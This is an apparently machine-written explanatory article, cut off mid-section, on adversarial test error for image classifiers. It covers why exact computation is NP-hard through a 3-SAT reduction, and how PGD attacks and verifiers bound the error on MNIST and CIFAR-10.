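# Adversarial test error: why it cannot be computed exactly, and how attacks and verifiers bound it

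## What is adversarial test error?

Adversarial test error is the fraction of test inputs for which at least one change from a fixed set of allowed changes makes a classifier give the wrong answer. It can be much higher than the ordinary error rate. In an example from the tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a small neural network misclassified about 1.1 percent of ordinary test digits, but a standard attack found changes that made it misclassify about 71 percent of the same digits without altering any pixel by more than a tenth of the range from black to white.

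### Classifiers, scores and margins

A classifier takes an input x, for instance an image written as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this by computing a score for every class and returning the class with the highest score. Write z_c(x) for the score of class c, f(x) for the label the network returns, and y for the correct label. The margin is the correct class's score minus the best score of any other class:

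$$m(x,y) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x)$$

If an image shows a 3, and the network gives a score of 7.1 to "3", 5.6 to "8" and less to everything else, the margin is 7.1 − 5.6 = 1.5. If the correct label were "8", the same scores would give a margin of −1.5. A positive margin means the network's answer is correct. A margin of zero is a tie, which counts as an error here.

Most networks in this literature are ReLU networks. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds constants, and applies the rectified linear unit, max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, every score is a linear function of the pixels, so the network as a whole is piecewise linear.

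Research on adversarial test error often uses two image sets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains handwritten digits. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a 28 by 28 grid of grey pixels with values from 0 to 255. CIFAR-10 is harder to classify and contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) lists 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. With three colour channels, each image has 3,072 numbers, compared with 784 for MNIST. Researchers usually divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1.

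### The perturbation set

Some limit on the adversary is necessary, since anyone who may replace a picture of a frog with a picture of a truck can "fool" any classifier. The perturbation set is that limit. In the usual choice the adversary may change every pixel at once, each by at most ε in either direction, provided that the result is still a valid image:

$$\Delta_\varepsilon(x) = \{\delta : |\delta_k| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ 0 \le x_k + \delta_k \le 1 \ \text{ for every pixel } k\}$$

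The images that meet the first condition form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, because the ℓ∞ norm of a change is its largest absolute entry. This ball is a cube centered on the original image, with one dimension per pixel value.

On MNIST a common radius is 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 grey levels. On CIFAR-10 the standard is 8/255, so a colour value of 128 may end up anywhere from 120 to 136. Researchers choose these radii by judging which changes should not affect the label. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses radii from earlier literature at which the true label should stay the same throughout the set. MNIST allows a larger radius than CIFAR-10 because its images are nearly binary. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), each pixel means roughly "ink" or "no ink",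 and people read the digits easily even at a radius of 0.25. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses radii up to 0.3.

Small differences in the set of allowed changes matter when comparing error rates. The tutorial's attack code, for instance, limits each pixel's change to 0.1 but does not keep the resulting value between 0 and 1, so its adversary has slightly more freedom than in the formula above.

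### The definition

For a test set of n images x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, adversarial test error at radius ε is

$$\mathrm{AdvErr}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{some } \delta \in \Delta_\varepsilon(x_i) \text{ gives } f(x_i+\delta) \neq y_i\,\big]$$

where the indicator **1**[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. One bad δ is enough to count an image as a failure, and the image counts only once however many bad δ there are. An image with no bad δ at all is a robust input. The fraction of robust inputs is the robust accuracy, which is one minus the adversarial test error.

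The word "some" is awkward to compute with, and the margin gives a way around it. An image fails exactly when the adversary can push its margin down to zero or below, so

$$\mathrm{AdvErr}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta_\varepsilon(x_i)} m(x_i+\delta,\, y_i) \le 0\Big]$$

The minimum exists because the scores vary continuously with the pixels and the perturbation set is closed and bounded. Nothing is lost in the rewriting. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, prove the equivalence for an arbitrary score function, with the sign of the margin reversed. The gain is that a yes-or-no question about infinitely many images becomes a question about the lowest value of one continuous function. (Finding that lowest value is still intractable in general.)

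Conventions differ on whether a tie between the correct class and another class counts as an error. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) calls an image non-robust only if another class can score strictly higher than the correct one. The choice matters only for images where the adversary can force a tie but nothing worse, which should hardly ever happen with real-valued scores.

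Adversarial test error is never below ordinary test error, because the adversary may choose δ = 0, so any image the network already misclassifies counts as a failure. The two errors are equal at ε = 0, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes the same equality for the corresponding accuracies. Adversarial test error also never falls as ε grows, because a larger cube contains every smaller one around the same image.

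Adversarial test error is nearly meaningless without its radius ε, because a large enough ε makes the error high for every classifier. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square. Whatever label a classifier gives that square is wrong for nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's test set has 1,000 images per class, so every classifier has an adversarial test error of at least 90 percent on CIFAR-10 at that radius.

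### Four quantities that are easy to confuse with it

Papers report several other numbers under similar names. The table shows how they differ on an invented test set of five MNIST-style images, with ε = 0.1. "Loss" is cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. The last column is the smallest radius at which the adversary can cause an error.

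| Image | Margin, image unchanged | Lowest margin within ±0.1 | Wrong under random noise? | Does one attack find an error? | Highest loss within ±0.1 | Distance to nearest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 3.0 | no | no | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.2 | no | no | 1.9 | 0.11 |
| C | 3.0 | −0.3 | no | yes | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| D | 2.5 | −0.1 | no | no | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| E | −1.0 | −4.0 | yes | yes | 4.1 | 0 |
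| All five | 20% error | **60% error** | 20% error | 40% error | mean 1.56 | mean 0.106 |

The adversarial test error is 60 percent, because C, D and E have a lowest margin of zero or less.

**Error under random noise** is only 20 percent in the table, lower than the adversarial error, and real networks show the same gap. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for a tailored change to each training image that would make a small MNIST network misclassify it. They found one for every image, with an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel. Larger distortions from Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused 0 percent error in the same network.

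Goodfellow and colleagues explain the gap with a linear score, w·x. The adversary moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction hurts, which shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 784 weights of equal size m and ε = 0.1, that is 78.4m. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.1 × √784 × m = 2.8m, as likely to help as to hurt. The adversary's shift is therefore 28 times as large, with pixel changes of the same size. Training on noise does not close the gap. A network they trained with random changes of ±0.25 per pixel still misread 86.2 percent of adversarial images, against 17.9 percent for a network trained on adversarial images. *Probabilistic robustness*, or how rarely random changes cause an error, is a legitimate goal but differs from worst-case robustness. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*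 (2026) cites earlier work in which random perturbations during training improved probabilistic robustness and left worst-case robustness near zero.

**Error under one named attack** is 40 percent in the table. An attack is a search for a harmful change, and this one missed the harmful change for image D. Error under an attack depends on both the network and the attack, so it changes with the attack. Mądry and colleagues measured three different errors for a single MNIST network at ε = 0.3, although its adversarial test error stayed the same. The measured error was 4.4 percent under a one-step attack. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, it was 6.8 percent with 40 steps from one starting point and 10.7 percent with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

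The error measured under a particular attack can be lower than the true adversarial test error, but never higher. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this downward bias with ordinary test loss, which is an unbiased estimate of the quantity people care about. Tjeng and colleagues computed the true adversarial test error for one small MNIST network at ε = 0.1. The network's ordinary test error was 1.89 percent, its error under PGD was 4.11 percent, and its adversarial test error was 4.38 percent. PGD therefore failed to find existing adversarial examples for 27 of the 10,000 test images.

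Inconsistent terminology makes this confusion worse. Tjeng and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy" to mean the true fraction of robust inputs, while *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) uses it to mean accuracy under a given attack.

**Worst-case loss** replaces the count of errors with the highest loss that the adversary can cause. A robust image can have a higher worst-case loss than one that is not robust, as image B (1.9) does compared with C and D (both below 1). Robey and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose that one change leaves a ten-class network almost undecided, with probability 0.11 on the correct class, 0.09 on one rival and 0.10 on each of the others. The answer is still correct, but the loss is −ln 0.11, about 2.21. Another change puts 0.49 on the correct class and 0.51 on a single rival, which makes the answer wrong but gives a loss of only about 0.71. An adversary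 who maximises the loss picks the first change and misses the error. A large worst-case loss therefore does not guarantee a wrong answer, although a very small one does guarantee a correct answer.

**Distance to the nearest error** is how far the adversary has to move an image to cause an error, while adversarial test error is the share of images that have an error within a set distance. In the table, three images out of five fail, but the mean distance is 0.106, slightly more than the radius, because one very secure image (A) pulls up the average. The mean alone could therefore suggest a mostly robust network. The full list of distances gives the adversarial test error at any ε, which is the share of images whose distance is at most ε.

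### Where the notion came from

Szegedy and colleagues, who named adversarial examples in 2013, looked for the smallest change to an image that makes the network output a chosen wrong label while keeping the pixels in range. They did not fix a radius for the change, so their formulation did not define an error rate at a radius. Brau and colleagues also credit Battista Biggio and co-workers, who studied evasion as a security problem and independently showed that small malicious changes could fool classifiers. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues fixed a radius and reported error rates, but only under their own one-step attack.

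Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, objected that researchers were using one algorithm to find adversarial examples, training a network on them, and then using the same algorithm to show that the network had improved. They repeated this procedure with an existing search algorithm on an MNIST network, at a radius of 20 grey levels. Measured with that algorithm, failures fell from 1.32 to 0.99 percent of test images, but a stronger search that Bastani and colleagues had built showed a drop of only 7.15 to 6.97 percent.

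To fix this, Bastani and colleagues defined *adversarial frequency*, without reference to any algorithm, as the probability that the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example is at most ε. This is almost the modern definition, and Tjeng and colleagues cite it as the source of theirs. But Bastani and colleagues compare the network's answer on the changed image with its answer on the original rather than with the true label. If a network gives the same wrong answer throughout the cube around an image, it counts as robust on that image under their definition but as failing under the current one.

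Mądry and colleagues then wrote the problem of training a robust network as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, S is the set of allowed changes and L is the loss. The designer picks the weights first, and the adversary, who knows them, then picks the worst change δ in S for each image. The formula describes training, but it also settled how people think about measurement. S is chosen first, to specify what the network should withstand, and any particular attack is an approximate way of solving the inner maximum. Adversarial test error comes from the same formula with the weights held fixed, the loss replaced by a count of errors, and the average taken over the test set. In 2026, Brau and colleagues still use the corresponding robust accuracy as their single figure of merit, but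 warn that in practice it "may not be operatively computable".

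## Why can it not be computed exactly?

A finite procedure can compute the exact adversarial test error of any ReLU network, for any test set and radius, given enough time. But no known procedure finishes in reasonable time for every network, and there is strong evidence that none ever will. Even for a single image, it is hard to tell whether some allowed change makes the network misclassify it. If we could do this quickly, we could repeat it for all 10,000 test images and count the errors.

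### Trying everything

The most direct method, running the network on every image in the perturbation set, is impossible because the set contains infinitely many images. Restricting the adversary to whole grey levels makes the set finite but still far too large to check. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, a pixel can move by up to 25 levels in either direction, so it can take up to 51 values. With 784 pixels, that allows up to 51⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 1,339 digits.

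A better method uses the piecewise linearity of a ReLU network. Under a fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, the scores are linear in the pixels, and the conditions for the pattern to occur (this unit's input is at least zero, that unit's input is at most zero) are linear inequalities. Finding the lowest margin for one rival class under the pattern therefore means minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. This is a linear program, which algorithms can solve efficiently. Solving one for each rival class under each pattern and keeping the lowest result gives the exact minimum margin.

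There can be too many patterns to check. A ReLU that is on for every allowed perturbation, or off for every one, has only one setting. An unstable ReLU is on for some and off for others, and each one can double the number of patterns, so k unstable ReLUs give up to 2ᵏ. For k = 20 that is about a million linear programs per rival class, which is feasible. For k = 300 it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that they and others had also seen this blow-up in practice when they gave the case distinctions to a general-purpose solver.

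Many activation patterns may never occur, especially if the network has few inputs. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) computed exact maxima for networks with three inputs and one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs. The ReLUs in such a network have 2³² combinations of on and off, over four billion. But each ReLU switches along a plane in the three-dimensional input space, and the maximum over a box is always reached at a point where three planes meet, counting the six faces of the box. Testing the 8,436 ways of choosing three of these 38 planes was therefore enough.

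This shortcut fails for images. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general upper bound, which is on the order of n^((L−1)d) linear pieces for a network with d inputs, L layers (counting the output layer) and at most n units in each hidden layer. The paper also shows how to list the pieces and solve a linear program on each, in time that grows at about the same rate. With 784 pixels and one hidden layer of 100 units, the bound is 100⁷⁸⁴, far larger than the 2¹⁰⁰ from counting patterns.

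### NP and coNP

Of course, a clever algorithm might avoid all this enumeration. Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt it.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Here the input describes the network, the image, its label and the radius. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding the evidence is hard. For example, solving a Sudoku puzzle may take a long time, but anyone can check a filled-in grid quickly. coNP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "no" has such evidence.

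Deciding whether an image has an adversarial example within the radius is a problem in NP. The obvious evidence for a yes answer is the adversarial image itself, which Katz and colleagues used in the first proof. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, noticed that pixels in this problem are real numbers and that the proof does not show that at least one adversarial image has few enough digits to write down. They instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs as evidence, which takes one bit per ReLU and can be checked with a linear program. An extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also proves the missing bound on the digits directly. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, points out that a 1985 theorem by Eduardo Sontag already covers the case. The theorem puts into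 NP every question of the form "is there an x such that ...", as long as the rest consists of linear equations and inequalities.

The opposite question, "is this image robust?", is in coNP, since an adversarial example is evidence for "no".

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but most researchers believe they do, because decades of work on thousands of NP-hard problems have not produced a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

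### A network that encodes a logic problem

One can prove that finding adversarial examples is NP-hard by translating a known NP-hard problem, usually 3-SAT, into it. An instance of 3-SAT is a formula made of m clauses about n true-or-false variables. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation, as in "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃". The problem is to decide whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

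Soltanalian's construction turns such a formula into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. The network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A literal has the value t = xᵢ if it is a plain variable and t = 1 − xᵢ if it is a negated one. For a clause whose literals have the values t₁, t₂ and t₃, the four ReLUs together contribute

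$$\frac{2}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\max\!\Big(0,\;t_j-\frac12\Big)\;-\;\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{t_1+t_2+t_3}{3}-\frac13\Big)$$

and the network's output g(x) is the sum of these contributions over all clauses. The first three ReLUs reward true literals. The fourth, which Soltanalian calls the overflow unit, takes back the surplus when more than one literal is true. For the clause "X₁ or X₂ or X₃" the arithmetic is short:

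| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | From the three literal units | Subtracted by the overflow unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | ⅔ × ½ = ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| (1, 1, 1) | ⅔ × 3⁄2 = 1 | 1 − ⅓ = ⅔ | ⅓ |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | ½ − ⅓ = 1⁄6 | −1⁄6 |

So when all inputs are 0 or 1, each true clause adds ⅓ to the output, however many of its literals are true, and each false clause adds 0. If u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false, the highest output at such inputs is (m − u)/3.

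An adversary does not have to choose zeros and ones, though, and the proof has to show that intermediate values never help. Let dⱼ be the distance from the jth literal's input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Because max(0, s) = (|s| + s)/2, the contribution of a clause simplifies to

$$\min\!\Big(\frac{t_1+t_2+t_3}{3},\;\frac13\Big)-\frac{d_1+d_2+d_3}{3}$$

Now suppose we round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1. If a clause is true after rounding, it contributes ⅓, and by the formula it cannot have contributed more before. If it is false after rounding, each of its literals was at most ½ before rounding, so tⱼ = dⱼ. The second term then cancels at least as much as the first term adds, so the clause contributed at most zero before rounding, and it contributes exactly zero afterwards. Rounding therefore never lowers the output, and the maximum of g over the box [0,1]ⁿ is exactly (m − u)/3.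 Soltanalian checked this numerically on 18 random formulas, whose networks had 72 to 188 ReLUs. The maxima found by an independent solver agreed with (m − u)/3 to within 10⁻¹⁴.

To turn g into a classifier, we use two classes, "high" with score g(x) and "low" with constant score m/3 − 1/6. The test image has every pixel at ½ and the correct label "low". There g equals −m/6, by the last row of the table, so the classifier labels the image correctly. With ε = ½, the perturbation set is the entire box [0,1]ⁿ. If the formula is satisfiable, the adversary can raise g to m/3, which beats the "low" score by 1/6. If it is not, every assignment leaves at least one clause false, so g never exceeds (m − 1)/3 and stays at least 1/6 below the "low" score.

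The grey image has an adversarial example exactly when the formula is satisfiable. On a test set containing only this image, the adversarial test error is 100 percent if the formula is satisfiable and 0 percent if it is not. An algorithm that computed adversarial test error exactly in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

A radius of ½ is much larger than anyone uses on real images, but the result also holds for any smaller radius ε, because the first layer can multiply each input's distance from ½ by 1/(2ε). For ε = 8/255, this factor is about 16.

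Two of Soltanalian's small examples show how similar a robust image and a vulnerable one can look. The first uses three variables and all eight clauses that contain each variable once, plain or negated. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the maximum of g is 7/3, below the threshold of 8/3 − 1/6 = 5/2, and the grey image is robust. The second example replaces one clause with a copy of another, which raises the maximum to 8/3, so the image has an adversarial example. Both networks have 32 ReLUs and the same output at the grey image. It is easy to check all eight corners of the box with three variables, but with 784 variables there are 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

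The slope of the network at the grey image does not help choose which corner to try. Near that image, the first term of the simplified formula stays at ⅓ for every clause and only the distances change, so the output rises equally fast whether a pixel moves towards 0 or 1.

### Which restrictions make the problem easier?

The networks in such proofs can be very simple. Katz and colleagues gave the first reduction from 3-SAT in 2017, but it had a flaw. It used a small sub-network that was supposed to accept only inputs within some tiny distance of 0 or 1, and Sälzer and Lange found that it also accepts an input at twice that distance from 0. Katz and colleagues repaired this in a 2021 version. Sälzer and Lange also corrected the sub-network, and used it to prove that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It also stays NP-hard if all weights and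 constants come from a set of three numbers: zero, one positive and one negative.

The problem remains hard even when every layer is narrow. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that it is NP-complete for ReLU networks with four inputs and at most four units in each layer, and that the matching robustness question is coNP-complete. The difficulty in these networks comes from their depth. According to Froese and colleagues, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers can grow.

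If the number of layers is fixed, having few inputs helps somewhat, because listing all the linear pieces takes time n^((L−1)d), which is polynomial for a fixed d. But the exponent grows with d, and Froese and colleagues show that this is close to the best possible, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis is an unproved but widely used strengthening of P ≠ NP, under which 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. If it holds, the exponent for any algorithm must grow at least in proportion to d, so a better enumeration scheme will not make exact computation feasible in general for networks with 784 or 3,072 inputs.

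The lowest margin can be hard even to approximate. Froese and colleagues construct networks for which it is NP-hard to tell whether the maximum output over a box is positive. An estimate within any factor of the maximum, even a factor of a million, would have the right sign, so computing such an estimate is also NP-hard. Bournez and colleagues consider a four-unit-wide network that is applied to its own output up to a given number of times. Estimating the lowest output it can reach, on a scale from 0 to 1, is NP-hard for any fixed absolute error below ¼.

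Many modern networks use smooth activations such as tanh or GELU instead of ReLU, and for these the error may not be computable even in principle. Bournez and colleagues note that whether any algorithm can answer the exact question for such networks depends on contested hypotheses. They therefore study a version with a tolerance δ, in which the answer must be "yes" if some input brings the output within δ of the error region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is accepted. This version is still NP-complete, even for networks only six units wide. The proof covers the common smooth activations, but not the attention layers in transformers.

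Limiting the number of ReLUs does make the problem tractable, as Sälzer and Lange point out. A fixed bound on the number of ReLUs also bounds the number of on/off patterns, so an algorithm can try them all in polynomial time. The same argument works for a network with many ReLUs if few of them are unstable and the algorithm knows which ones.

### What a fast method has to miss

The reduction also limits methods that do not try to compute the exact error. Suppose that a polynomial-time attack found an adversarial example for every image that has one. Then we could translate any 3-SAT formula into a network and run the attack on the grey image. The formula would be satisfiable if the attack succeeded and unsatisfiable if it failed. So unless P = NP, every polynomial-time attack fails on some image that has an adversarial example.

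The argument for verifiers is nearly the same. A verifier tries to prove that no allowed perturbation causes an error, and it is sound if it never certifies an image that is not robust. If a sound, polynomial-time verifier certified every robust image, then every image it left uncertified would have an adversarial example, and the verifier could again be used to decide 3-SAT in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, every sound polynomial-time verifier therefore leaves some robust images uncertified.

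Running an attack and a verifier together does not guarantee an exact value for adversarial test error. If the attack misses an image's adversarial example, the image is still not robust, so a sound verifier cannot certify it and it stays undecided. In a test set containing only that image, the attack's lower bound on adversarial test error is 0 percent and the verifier's upper bound is 100 percent.

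Even a good fast attack must fail in infinitely many cases, because a programmer could store a finite list of exceptions in a lookup table and so make the attack perfect. Random starting points, which many versions of PGD use, do not solve the problem. If a fast randomised attack had, say, a two-thirds chance of success on every image with an adversarial example, then randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Researchers consider that about as unlikely as P = NP.

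One advantage of attacks over verifiers is that anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the network once on the changed image. A proof of robustness may take much longer to check. Because the robustness question is coNP-complete, some robust images have no short proof in any format, unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. For those images, a verifier would need an impractical amount of time just to write down a proof.

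### But are trained networks like this?

The theorems are about the worst case, in which a network encodes a logic problem. Nobody trains a network to do that, and networks trained on photographs or digits may well never come close to the worst case.

Good evidence supports a version of this objection. Katz and colleagues compare verification to 3-SAT, which solvers can often handle reasonably fast in practice despite the bad worst case. They tested their verifier on 45 networks for a prototype system that warns unmanned aircraft about possible collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so the naive count of on/off patterns was the 2 × 10⁹⁰ mentioned earlier, yet they proved several properties. One was that the system always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. During the search, many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter. Those networks had only five inputs,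 but the small MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues evaluated exactly had 784.

A stronger form of the objection is that hard networks depend on a delicate arrangement of weights that training would never produce. Similar arguments hold for other problems. For example, the simplex method for linear programming takes exponential time on some contrived inputs, but adding a little random noise to the numbers makes it fast on average, which largely explains why it works so well in practice.

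Soltanalian examined whether noise helps here too, by adding independent Gaussian noise to every weight and constant. With a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), no exact verifier runs in polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network with weights between −1 and 1, again unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve all of NP.

The 1/6 gap from the reduction above is too small to prove this, because noise in thousands of weights can add up to more than 1/6. Soltanalian instead uses a theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those where every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The maximum of g is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between these values is m/60 away from both. This distance and the total effect of the noise both grow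 with the number of clauses, but at this noise level the distance grows faster. The chance that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04 percent for 64 clauses.

I would not read too much into this result, because the noise is small and an adversary still designed the starting network. Soltanalian also states that the theorem does not predict how long a verifier takes on trained networks. The theorem does rule out one simple explanation of why trained networks might be easy to verify, which is that their weights are messy numbers instead of neat fractions. Any better explanation has to come from what training does to a network.

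Soltanalian lists a few candidates that the theorem leaves open, including a small number of unstable ReLUs, special architectures and large margins that result from training.

The number of unstable ReLUs is probably the most important of these. Bournez and colleagues describe it as the quantity that governs complete verifiers in practice, meaning verifiers that settle every image if given enough time. It depends on the radius as well as the network, because more ReLUs can switch within a larger perturbation set. A network that is easy to evaluate exactly at one radius can therefore be impractical to evaluate exactly at a slightly larger one.

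NP-hardness also doesn't determine the running time for any single network, because it describes how running time grows over an infinite family of networks. For one particular network and test set, the exact computation always finishes in finite time, which may be a minute or longer than the age of the universe. The theorems don't predict how many images in an ordinary test set will stay undecided, either. A fast attack and a fast verifier could together settle all 10,000 MNIST test images for one network and almost none for another without contradicting the theorems.

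## How does a PGD attack give a lower bound?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches the perturbation set around each test image for a change that makes the network misclassify it. Each success proves that an image is not robust, so the share of images for which PGD succeeds is a lower bound on the adversarial test error.

### One run of the attack

PGD needs access to the network's weights, because it uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gradient has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. For the ℓ∞ ball, a run goes as follows:

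1. Change every pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε, and clip the result to the valid range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α, up if its gradient entry is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Project back into the ball: if a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest value that is not.
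5. Clip every pixel to the valid range again.
6. Run the network on the new image. If the answer is wrong, stop and record the image as broken. Otherwise go back to step 2, until the allotted number of steps runs out.

A restart repeats the whole run from a new random point. Steps 2 to 5 fit into one formula:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y))\big)$$

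Here Π replaces any change with the nearest one in the perturbation set. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 colour levels and steps of 2. Suppose a pixel started at 128, now stands at 121 and has a negative gradient entry. The step takes it to 119, which is 9 levels from the original, so the projection sets it to 120. A pixel that started at 250 and now stands at 254 could step up to 256, which is still inside the ball, but clipping sets it to 255.

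The formula uses the sign of the gradient because, to a first approximation, the signed step increases the loss more than any other move of at most α per pixel. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is the special case with a single step of α = ε from the unchanged image. As Cevher (2024) notes in a lecture, the word "descent" is misleading because the attack increases the loss.

An ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, ‖δ‖₂, instead of the change to each pixel. The step is α times the gradient divided by its length, so pixels with larger gradient entries move further. The projection leaves δ unchanged if its length is at most ε and otherwise multiplies every entry by ε/‖δ‖₂. Clipping pixel values to the valid range afterwards cannot move the image out of the ball, because it never increases the change to any pixel.

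### Every success is a witness

The lower bound doesn't depend on how PGD works. Let bᵢ be 1 if the attack found some δ in the perturbation set of image i that makes the network wrong, and 0 if it did not. The definition of adversarial test error counts image i whenever such a δ exists, found or not, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i \;\le\; \mathrm{AdvErr}(\varepsilon)$$

If the attack finds a δ that makes the network misclassify the changed image, and that image lies in the perturbation set, then δ proves that an adversarial example exists. Running the network once on the changed image confirms the misclassification. The proof holds even if the attack used wrong gradients or a badly chosen step size.

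An attack that leaves the perturbation set may not give a valid lower bound. The attack code in *From adversarial examples to training robust models* lets pixels leave the valid range, so its 71 percent error is a lower bound for a slightly larger set, but not necessarily for the set clipped to that range.

One adversarial example is enough to count an image as an error, so it makes sense to pool everything the attack tries. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) checks for an error at every step of every restart and counts an image as robust only if it finds none. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends taking the worst result for each image across all attacks. If one run breaks images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another breaks images 41 to 90, the pooled lower bound is 90 percent, while each run alone gives 50 percent.

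Occasionally the lower bound alone determines the adversarial test error. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, attacked small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey 28 by 28 pictures of clothing, using 20 steps of size ε/4 from each of three random starts. At a radius of 0.1, the attack broke all 10,000 test images for an ordinarily trained network, so that network's adversarial test error is exactly 100 percent. For a network trained on PGD images at the same radius, the attack broke 27.02 percent of the test images. From the attack alone, we know only that this network's adversarial test error is between 27.02 and 100 percent.

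### Why a failed search proves nothing

The loss of a ReLU network, as a function of the image, can have many local maxima, so PGD may end at one that is not the highest. If the loss were concave, PGD with well-chosen step sizes would reach the maximum.

A contrived example shows how badly this can go. Take an image with all 784 pixels at 0.5, a radius of 0.1, and a network whose margin depends only on the average change a over all pixels:

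$$m = 1 + 4a - 34\,\max(0,\; a - 0.05)$$

| Average change a | −0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.3 |

Brightening every pixel by 0.1 causes an error. But when the brightness change a is below 0.05, the margin falls as the pixels get darker, so PGD darkens all of them and ends at a = −0.1 with a margin of 0.6. The projection undoes any further step.

With a single pixel, restarts would usually work. A quarter of random starts would land above 0.05, and PGD would succeed from each of them, so ten starts would all fail only about 6 percent of the time. With 784 pixels, the random changes nearly cancel when averaged. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a start has an average above 0.05 is less than 1 in 10⁴², so in practice every restart ends at the same dark image with the same loss. But the exact method from the previous section would find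 the error with two linear programs, because this network has only one unstable ReLU.

### What the settings do

A poor choice of settings leaves the lower bound valid but lower than it needs to be.

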